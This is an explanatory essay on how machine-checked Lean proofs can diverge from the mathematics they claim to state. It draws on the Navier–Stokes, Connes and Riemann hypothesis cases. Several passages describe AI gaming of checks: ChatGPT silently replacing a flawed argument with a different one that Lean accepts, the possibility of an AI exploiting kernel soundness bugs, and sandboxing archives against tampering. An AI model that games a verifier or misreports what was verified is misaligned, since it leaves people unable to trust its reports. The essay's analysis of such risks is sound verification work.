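Suppose a Lean file defines a prime as a whole number n that has no divisor strictly between 1 and n. This matches the usual definition for every n from 2 upwards, but it also counts 0 and 1 as primes, because no whole number lies strictly between 1 and 0 or between 1 and 1. One can then use 1, 2 and 3 to prove the theorem "some three consecutive whole numbers are all prime". The proof is correct and the kernel accepts it, but anyone who reads only the theorem will believe something false.

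### Why a checker can't settle this

A checker compares formal objects with each other, such as a line of a proof with a rule. The ordinary meaning of "prime", which people learn from textbooks, lectures and examples, isn't a formal object. Someone would have to write it down in Lean before a machine could compare it with the file's definition.

Mathlib already defines primes, so one could try to prove that the two definitions agree. The attempt would fail at 0 and 1, exposing the mistake. But Mathlib's definition might be wrong too, and proving that it isn't would take a third definition, which would raise the same question. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, call this the grounding regress. It ends only when someone reads a definition and judges that it means the right thing. They take the argument from the philosopher James Fetzer, who made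 a similar point in 1988 about programs and physical machines.

Some statements have a clear meaning despite the regress. Nobody worries about what 1 + 1 = 2 means in Lean, and a mistake in Mathlib's definition of a prime would have broken many later theorems. A statement's meaning gets harder to judge as it depends on more definitions, and less familiar ones.

The regress rules out a proof that a formal statement matches an informal one, but it doesn't establish Kallel and El Louadi's further conclusion that only a human can judge whether the two match. An AI system could also read both and give an opinion, as a human expert does, and either the AI or the expert could be wrong.

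### Theorems that are true but miss the point

The easiest way to prove too much is to assume a contradiction, and people can do this by accident. Lean's natural numbers stop at 0, so a subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0 instead, and 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this might write:

`theorem small (n : Nat) (h : n - 5 < 0) : n = 100 := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)`

This theorem is true only because no natural number satisfies its hypothesis, but it looks like a proof that every number below 5 equals 100. The contradiction can also be much further from the theorem. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) mentions the trick of declaring inconsistent variables earlier in the file, where a reader may not look.

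Lean also defines division by 0. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Lean sets any number divided by 0 equal to 0. This causes no contradiction, because the rule that (a/b) × b = a applies only when b isn't 0. But it changes what some statements mean. For example, "There is a number x for which 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean.

The order of "every" and "some" also matters. It is true that for every whole number there is some larger one, but false that some whole number is larger than every other. In a formal statement, these two claims can differ only in which of two symbols comes first.

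Kallel and El Louadi give an example from Flyspeck, the project led by Thomas Hales that produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Hales's version concerns the spheres inside a ball of radius r, and it limits their density to

π/√18 + c/r,

where c is a constant. Scharf observed in 2017 that c may depend on the arrangement in this version, whereas the intended statement has one c that works for all arrangements.

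The conjecture follows from either version. For any single arrangement, c/r shrinks towards zero as the ball grows, so the density in the limit is at most π/√18. The version with one constant would also give a single estimate, valid for every arrangement, of how fast this happens. The last step, from balls to the whole of space, is an informal argument that Hales openly left outside the formal statement, and someone has to check it.

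The display can also mislead a reader. Proof assistants print formulas in a convenient notation that hides many details. In the 1990s Robert Pollack separated the question of whether a machine-checked proof is valid from the question of what it proves. Freek Wiedijk later called a proof assistant "Pollack-consistent" if, roughly, it can read back any formula it has printed and get the same formula. He showed that many systems of the time failed this test. In Lean, a file can declare that "+" between whole numbers stands for multiplication. Lean will then accept a proof of 2 + 3 = 6 and display it that way, although the kernel has checked only that 2 × 3 = 6.

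### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had used 10,000 AI agents to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reported. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI said they can, because in rare cases they make the fluid's speed infinite at some points. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused the company of racing to publish before them after hearing about their work. OpenAI denied this.

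The 166-page prose proof came with a proof in Lean, and Scientific American wrote that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness". But the certification covers only the Lean proof. Certifying the prose too would have been useful, since few people could check it by reading. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

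The announcement led Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) to study, in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, how a Lean proof can differ from the prose proof it is meant to translate. In one example, which needs only school algebra, they gave ChatGPT a bad proof of the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and claimed that neither factor is negative. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only the result might think that Lean had confirmed the original argument.

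This is a general problem with autoformalization, in which an AI system translates informal mathematics into a formal language. If success only means that Lean accepts the result, the AI will keep revising its translation until Lean does. Lean would never accept a faithful translation of a wrong argument, so the AI has to find another argument.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. One of the paper's lemmas concerns functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges glued together. Let N be the operation of taking a function's derivative in a certain fixed direction, and let N⁻¹F be the function from which N produces F. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order r ever reach. The paper has

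‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

while the closest theorem in the Lean code amounts to

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

where C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker, because it needs a limit on one more derivative of F.

F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|^(m+4). Undoing N can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³. On a two-dimensional torus, the sum over all frequencies is finite for any power above 2, so a power of 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses a power of 4, which requires the extra derivative.

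The exponents in the paper are therefore consistent. The mismatch means only that Lean hasn't checked the paper's bound, and it is no reason to think the bound is false.

The other discrepancy is that the Lean code uses a different method of proof from the paper. To show that two solutions have the same velocity, the paper bounds a term that contains the difference between their pressures. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the velocities. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and Bastounis and colleagues couldn't recover the paper's bound from it. The paper cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, whereas the Lean proof avoids that theorem by using derivatives. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the time interval and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

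These mismatches remove a reason for trusting the prose paper. Bastounis and colleagues say it needs the same peer review as any other paper, but they don't claim that it contains a mistake. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in her own work can't rely on Lean for it.

The mismatches don't undermine the formal theorem, because its proof never uses the paper's versions of these bounds. Hansen himself believes that the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can ignore the paper and check that the final Lean statement matches the prize problem, which is much less work than matching 166 pages of lemmas.

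Translating the Lean proof back into prose wouldn't avoid the difficulty, since someone would then have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Whether an expression is well defined can depend on problems harder than deciding whether a program ever stops, which Turing proved unsolvable. But their argument concerns the worst cases, and it doesn't show that the ambiguities in an ordinary paper are hard to resolve. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed ChatGPT to the two passages in the Navier–Stokes paper, it described both mismatches after about three minutes on each.

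### Ten results and 218 definitions

Five weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI released ten other results, on problems ranging from sphere packing to the difficulty of breaking certain codes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that a model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean.

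Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of this a person would have to read to check its meaning. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, and the files that contained only the statements came to 55.6 kilobytes, about a quarter of one per cent of the total. Nobody needs to read the proofs to find out what OpenAI proved.

But the statement files also contain 218 of their own definitions, supporting 38 theorems. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard meaning, as with the faulty definition of a prime. The files on a problem about finding the closest point in a lattice define their own Turing machines and their own version of NP, a standard class of computational problems. If the definition of "hard" is wrong, a theorem that a problem is hard means little. The project's records give its review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI system reviewed it. Kallel and El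 Louadi acknowledge that this doesn't prove that no person read the statements.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

A problem soon emerged with the fourth of the ten results. Groups are algebraic structures used to describe symmetry, and each group G has an associated algebra, L(G). Different groups can have the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens for groups with two particular properties (Weisstein, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*). These are property (T) and ICC, which requires every element g except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, meaning elements of the form hgh⁻¹ with h in the group. OpenAI claimed to have constructed infinitely many different groups that have both properties and share one algebra.

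A day later J. L. Nielsen posted a critique of the disproof, claiming to have traced all 37,000 lines of the Lean code and found that one of the groups had neither property, according to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关*. Nielsen objected that the Lean lemmas about ICC concern a transformed version of the group, while the group itself has central elements. A central element commutes with everything, so its only conjugate is itself, which would mean that the group isn't ICC.

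Nielsen wrote these objections in Lean too. According to the critique's abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mathstodon in September, they compile with "zero errors and zero sorry". So both sides said their Lean code passed. Two accepted proofs can't contradict each other unless Lean has a soundness bug or its axioms are inconsistent. If both sets of code do pass, the two sides must be talking about different groups or using different definitions.

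Kallel and El Louadi found that OpenAI's formal statement explicitly includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. They still think that reading the statement can't settle the dispute, because the dispute is about whether the lemmas apply to the group that OpenAI constructed. That seems too pessimistic, because the kernel wouldn't have accepted the proof if its lemmas didn't apply to the groups in the theorem. If the theorem is that groups with the required properties exist, and its definitions are right, then it disproves the conjecture even if its groups are not the ones described in the prose.

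Checking the definitions takes an expert. The statement is only 223 lines long, but it has 22 definitions of its own, including one for property (T) and one for the algebra L(G). Kallel and El Louadi give an example of what can go wrong. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and the statement tests property (T) only on spaces in the same universe as the group. If that left out spaces that matter, a group could pass the test without having the property. The restriction is probably harmless for OpenAI's groups, which are countable. When a countable group lacks property (T), some fairly small space always shows this, and the lowest universe contains a copy of that space. But an auditor has to know both Lean and the mathematics to notice that the restriction needs checking.

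In late August Kallel and El Louadi still described the dispute as unresolved. A mathematician at OpenAI had rebutted the critique, and other commentators had found an apparent error in its group theory, but Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had publicly reported on the 223 lines. In December Singal, in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, found no sign that the Center for Topological Physics, the institute named on the critique, was a legitimate scientific institution. This is a reason to read the critique carefully, but it doesn't show the objection is wrong.

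The conjecture now looks false even if OpenAI's proof is wrong. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives a different pair of groups with both properties and the same algebra. Zhou developed the argument with GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Unlike OpenAI's proof, Zhou's is mainly in prose, with selected parts checked in Lean. Anthropic's website has another claimed counterexample, in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*.

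*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) surveys 18 assessments of the ten results. Only one covered the Connes chapter, and it judged the construction sound. The paper also points out that Zhou's work confirms that the conjecture is false but does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim that infinitely many different groups can share one algebra. The critique was still circulating in September, while Weisstein's reference entry lists the conjecture as disproved.

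The assessments of the ten results confirmed no errors in any main theorem. One reviewer reported an error in the chapter on quantum games but later withdrew it. A formula in that chapter has a bar over a symbol, which changes its meaning from "success" to "failure". The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the error was in the extracted formula, not in the one OpenAI wrote.

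### Misstated benchmark problems

Benchmarks, the collections of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems, give some idea of how often formal statements are wrong. A system usually gets credit for a problem when Lean accepts its proof.

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published proofs by two AI systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. All 635 passed the kernel's check, although eleven used `native_decide` and so also relied on the compiler. But for the problems that DeepSeek's system had solved in the test half of the miniF2F benchmark, an automated score flagged 15.2 per cent of the formal statements as not matching the original problem.

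The score compares the wording of the two versions, so it is a crude way to judge any one problem. The overall rate is more believable because it is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts found in another study. Mismatches like these make benchmark results hard to interpret, since a wrong statement may be much easier than the intended problem, or impossible to prove.

梦晨 mentions a larger audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including empty theorems and statements with counterexamples. The figure is a total rather than a rate, and one faulty problem could account for several findings.

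### How to make a statement easier to trust

Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist. Other mathematicians have already read them and proved theorems with them, so a reader has fewer new definitions to check. But Mathlib still lacks some of what people need to state research problems. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean. In December 2025 it had more than 4,000 lines of supporting material outside Mathlib, according to one contributor to the discussion that Rute started.

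It also helps to agree on the statement before anyone claims a proof. Collections such as Formal Conjectures can serve as registries of agreed statements, and comparator or a similar tool, SafeVerify, can check submitted proofs against them. This stops an author from quietly replacing a hard problem with an easier one or exploiting misleading notation. Rute warns that the registered statement may itself be wrong, but many people can look for the mistake, and they only have to find it once.

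This works better for famous problems than for ordinary lemmas. Timothy Chow, another contributor to the same discussion, thought it considerably harder to deal systematically with a paper whose author claims that Lean has validated some lemma, because the average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches the prose. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper has a famous theorem at the end and a great many lemmas leading to it.

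Someone who has to write a new definition can test it by proving consequences it should have. With the faulty definition of a prime, one could prove "2 is prime" and "91 is not prime", but the attempt to prove "1 is not prime" would fail and expose the mistake. For a definition of property (T), one could prove that some groups known to have the property satisfy the definition and that some known to lack it don't. As with any testing, a wrong definition may pass every check its author thinks of. A proof that the new definition is equivalent to an established one is much better, because it covers every case and leaves only the established definition to judge.

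Someone has to read the statement. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that journals make this a named and credited job, and that published results carry a label showing how much has been checked. The lowest level would mean only that a kernel had accepted the proof. Higher levels would mean that a named expert had audited the statement or argued in print that it matches the informal claim.

An outside expert can't check what a statement means while it is secret. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, "exists" in the mathematical sense. It said it had finished a Lean version, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that the announcement didn't make clear what "existence" meant. He first guessed that OpenAI had proved existence only for a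 small, finite volume of space. After a reader's comment, he concluded that the company appeared to be claiming it for infinite space, as the Millennium Prize problem requires.

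## How was the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked?

Levent Alpöge gave mathematicians a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis with almost no explanation, less than a month after OpenAI announced a Yang–Mills claim without a proof they could check.

The Riemann zeta function is given by the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for complex numbers s where that sum converges, and it is extended to every other complex number except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only at numbers whose real part is 1/2.

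### What Alpöge released

Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and announced the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut. He called the timing "horrible" but denied the cynical explanation for it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. On 20 November he posted a four-page note and a Lean archive in 14 parts, but no paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers who unpacked the archive's 17 million lines counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

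The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov used polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as x³ vanishes at 0 with multiplicity three. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting, where he and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

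He doesn't claim to understand the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He took his description of the parts Claude worked out from a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense".

Alpöge also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said this length surprised him more than the claim did. Three days after the release, Alpöge said the page count was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He said of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." The garbage mostly adds computer time to the checking, because a useless lemma does no harm if its proof is valid.

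### Compiling the files and looking for gaps

Eight days before the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explained how to judge a Lean proof written by an AI system, with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in mind. This means checking whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the release. This ruled out missing files and steps that Lean would reject. Within a day, dozens of other people had compiled the archive too, and the Lean and Mathlib communities say that they all got the same exported proof. Identical results on dozens of machines are unlikely to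 have come from a corrupted download, a random hardware error or the full-disk bug, which was still present in the version of Lean that Sutherland used.

Lean code can compile with a proof step missing, because Lean only gives a warning for `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Volunteers searched the text of the archive and found no `sorry`, no new axioms and none of the shortcuts that bypass the kernel. But a text search can miss a `sorry` that a program generates during compilation. It would still appear in Lean's list of the axioms a theorem depends on, and for each of the archive's five main theorems that list contained only the three standard axioms.

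### Matching the statement

The main theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll described that definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. In the same project, they proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions, using much of the same theory.

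The definition is that for every complex number s, if `riemannZeta s = 0`, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding 1 can't hide a real counterexample, because the zeta function has no value there. Lean assigns it one only by convention, as it does for division by 0.

Someone could still have changed the definition in the copy of Mathlib that the proof used. Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 from libraries Mathlib needs, with the official versions. They matched byte for byte.

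The archive could also have given a familiar name to a different statement. To rule this out, the community wrote a challenge file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two separate tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same as the one in the challenge file.

Anyone who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can look at a consequence instead. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about divisors. It says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than

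e^γ × n × ln(ln n),

where e^γ is a constant, about 1.781. Maier reports that someone combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, and that the combined proof passed a full comparator run. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function or complex numbers, so its statement is much easier to audit.

### Keeping the archive away from the checkers

Nobody had read all 175,187 files, and any of them could have contained a program that tampered with Lean during compilation or fetched something from the internet. So volunteers rebuilt the archive in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine. The rebuild produced exactly the same export as before, 61.6 gigabytes of data with no programs in it.

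The kernel's correctness mattered more than usual here. According to Maier, some of the code skips the front end's usual checks, one of which would have caught the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is also hard enough that an AI system might find a soundness bug before it found a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls exploiting such a bug to cheat theoretical so far, and says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

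Lean's own kernel rechecked the compiled files one at a time and accepted them all. Nanoda accepted the full export in 28 minutes on 80 threads. Con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64 threads.

Lean4lean accepted 175,182 files but didn't finish checking the other five, because some calculations exceeded its limit on the number of steps. It accepted those five after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one of its data types. A newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof, and by 22 November con-ron had accepted the proof too.

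Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof can be wrong only if all these programs have unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is nearly right, but the programs also share some assumptions, such as the axioms, and several read the same export. A fault in the export tool could in principle have changed the statement in both the challenge and the proof, so that they still matched. The checks by Lean's kernel and lean4lean help guard against this because they used the compiled files instead of the export.

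### Checkers with correctness proofs

Con-leche was the first checker for Lean written in Lean and proved consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that set theory contains objects for which all the accepted statements are true. No such objects exist for `False`, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless set theory is inconsistent or the program doesn't run as written.

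The correctness proof addresses both a possible programming mistake in the checker and a possible flaw in Lean's logic that the 17-million-line proof could depend on. It doesn't cover the compiler and runtime used to run con-leche. Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, helps with this gap because a fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to recur in Rust's. Con-ron has its own proof that it follows con-leche's method.

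This evidence is less independent than it looks, because Claude, Anthropic's model, helped to find the proof, build one of its checkers and run the tests. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked that correctness proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein also used Claude Code to run their checks. A reader who suspects Claude of cheating should give more weight to nanoda and Lean's own kernel. That reader can also repeat the work with the export and instructions that Sutherland has published, though Comparator needs about 100 gigabytes of memory.

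### What the communities certified

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the announcement. The day before, Hindustan Times had expected the checks to take weeks.

Their certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and his other four theorems include a version of it for every Dirichlet L-function. These functions multiply the terms of the zeta sum by a repeating pattern of numbers, and mathematicians use them to study questions such as how many primes end in 7. Sutherland and Rubinstein checked all five theorems. Many mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much wider families of functions, which the archive doesn't cover, but the version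 for Dirichlet L-functions is enough for Miller's test for prime numbers.

The statement about L-functions needs more care than the one about the zeta function. With the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, …, only the odd numbers remain in the sum, which then equals

(1 − 1/2^s) × ζ(s),

where ζ(s) is the zeta function. The first factor is zero at s = 2πi/ln 2, which has real part 0. If someone took Mathlib's definition and simply put "L-function" where it says "zeta function", the result would be false. Rubinstein's verification page therefore prints the five theorems and explains why each says what it should.

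### The unfinished runs and the shorter proof

According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the official kernel's check of the full export and an end-to-end run of comparator were both still running in Sutherland's update of 22 November. The communities had already listed the official kernel among the programs that checked the export. Many people were working on it, so someone else may have finished the kernel check first. Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, had said he was waiting for the comparator result.

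Three days later, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic released their two shorter proofs, which Claude had written, with the same five theorem statements. Rubinstein ran the compact one through comparator, and all six of its kernels accepted it after five hours. He had to run it without the sandbox, which his computer cluster didn't allow, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. The unfinished runs therefore matter much less, because the case for the theorems no longer depends on the original 17 million lines.

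The shorter proof also makes an accidental kernel bug a less likely explanation, because the bug would have had to survive a thorough rewrite. Outside volunteers had tried deleting unused code from the original but could remove only about 8 per cent, and their version never compiled, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries and repackaged it. Some parts needed new arguments. The result builds in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented one. Even so, its authors said that no mathematician had read it in full.

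### Reception

According to Maier, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". Few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis, which also makes it easier to believe that the checkers accepted a real proof. Singal's December article was about someone who claimed to have debunked the proof. To show that the theorem remains unproved, a critic would have to find a fault in the statement, in the axioms, or in every checker that accepted the proof.

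The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still described the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A Lean archive on a personal website doesn't meet the first requirement, no matter how many programs accept it.

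A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) began *Initial Thoughts on RH* with "Amazing!" but added that understanding is the goal, and that mathematics isn't a race to prove things "by button pressing". Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, said a proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" for different branches of mathematics if it was both correct and understood (repeated in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*).

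Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, announced a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Persiflage thought the announcement was a mistake because it seemed to lend Vakil's authority to an unconfirmed proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that the manuscript is 940 pages long and that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Mathematicians were still working through it the following week.

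## Is reading by people a safer check?

Mathematicians could check Masullo's 940 pages only by reading them. Reading has a mixed record as a check, but most textbook theorems rest on it, so it is the fair standard for judging Lean.

### The argument for reading

In the 1970s some computer scientists hoped to replace much software testing with formal proofs that programs meet their specifications. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that this would fail because its supporters misunderstood why people believe theorems.

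In their account, a mathematician who finds a proof first explains it to a colleague at a blackboard. If the colleague finds it interesting and believable, the mathematician writes it up and circulates a draft, and referees later read it. Readers who are convinced restate the argument in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. Each step is another chance to find a mistake. When Paul Cohen used a technique called forcing to prove a theorem in set theory in 1964, hardly anyone understood it. Other mathematicians then reinterpreted it in algebraic terms and connected it with more familiar ideas, and by 1979 graduate students were learning it routinely.

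De Millo and colleagues thought that a formal proof about a program would get none of this attention. It would run to dozens of tedious pages, which nobody would read, let alone simplify or reuse. People would have to believe it "as a pure act of faith" or not at all. They also feared that believing it would do harm through what they called the Titanic effect, in which people who think something can't fail tend to remove its other safeguards.

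Their argument was about programs, but it applies even more clearly to a 17-million-line proof of a theorem. Forty-seven years later, two of them, DeMillo and Lipton, made a similar case against Lean in *The Industrialization of Noise*.

### Replies

The 1979 argument rested partly on predictions that turned out to be wrong. De Millo and colleagues expected formal proofs of serious theorems to be impossibly long, and an automatic verifier to return "NOT VERIFIED" for every real program. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, point out that a formal proof can use earlier theorems, as a prose proof does, instead of going back to the axioms every time. By 2009 people had written formal proofs of several well-known theorems, including the four-colour theorem, in 30,000 to 75,000 lines each.

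The lack of readers is a harder objection to answer. In an early reply from 1979, which Asperti and colleagues quote, W. D. Maurer compared a verifier to a compiler. Programmers trust the compiler, so nobody reads the machine code it produces. That trust has social origins too, since many people use the compiler and report its faults. In the same way, mathematicians can read and argue about Lean's kernel instead of each proof it accepts. They also read and reuse Mathlib, which gives its definitions what Kallel and El Louadi call "the weight of many eyes".

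Reading the kernel didn't prevent the soundness bugs of 2026. Even lean4lean's developers, who knew part of the kernel well enough to copy its design, missed the Collatz bug. The advantage of a shared kernel is that a machine can quickly recheck everything after a repair, whereas if a referee turns out to have been careless, someone has to reread every paper he approved.

A valid proof is still valid if nobody has read it, and a sound checker gives us a reason to think it is valid. Kallel and El Louadi therefore go too far in still defending what they see as the central claim of 1979, that readers make mathematics trustworthy and so an unreadable proof can't be trusted at all.

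The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who wrote a letter to the editor in reply to the 1979 paper, later said that the paper had made some excellent observations. He objected that it offered a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only naive supporters believed in. Asperti and colleagues likewise expect formal checking and the usual social processes to work together. This happened to some extent with the Riemann proof. Nobody read all of it, but within a week people had rerun it, tried to prune it, and rewritten it.

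### How well reading has worked

The 1979 paper contains a good deal of evidence against relying on readers. It cites an estimate by Stanisław Ulam that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year. Most were ignored, and only a tiny fraction were ever understood and believed by a sizeable group. The long social process is therefore what famous theorems go through. An ordinary theorem may have had few careful readers besides its author and referees.

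Even a famous theorem can have a flawed proof for years. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof. He showed that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He then removed that region and supposed that four colours were enough for the rest of the map. If the neighbours used at most three colours, the missing region could have a fourth. If they used all four, Kempe's method was to free one by swapping two colours in part of the map, for example by exchanging red and green in a connected patch of regions with those colours.

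When the missing region has five neighbours, this sometimes takes two swaps. Each swap works on its own, but the first can recolour the regions that were stopping the second from spreading, and the second may then put back the colour Kempe was trying to remove.

Mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Colorful Problem That Has Long Frustrated Mathematicians*, Heawood also showed that Kempe's method proves five colours are enough. He later studied maps on surfaces with holes, but his own proof about them was incomplete, and nobody had a full one until 1968.

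Kempe's mistake was hard to see because the theorem is true, so no map could be a counterexample, and because his method usually works. A proof checker would have rejected the argument, since no valid step leads from "each swap works alone" to "both work together". If fifty readers had each had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing the mistake, at least one would almost certainly have found it. Either very few people read the proof carefully, or the same step misled one reader after another, just as several programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made mistakes on the same inputs.

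Refereeing does sometimes catch errors. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, almost entirely alone, and presented his proof in 1993. A reviewer then found a serious gap, which took Wiles another year to repair.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After three years, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* said they believed the proof but couldn't check it thoroughly. Asperti and colleagues explain that many of its low-level parts had no general idea behind them to guide a reader. The journal published a short version in 2005 and posted the code and data on its website without reviewing them.

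Hales responded by starting the Flyspeck project. In an October 2026 post quoted by The Indian Express, he recalled that its formal proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. AI systems have since made such work much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The result was 13 million lines long and followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument.

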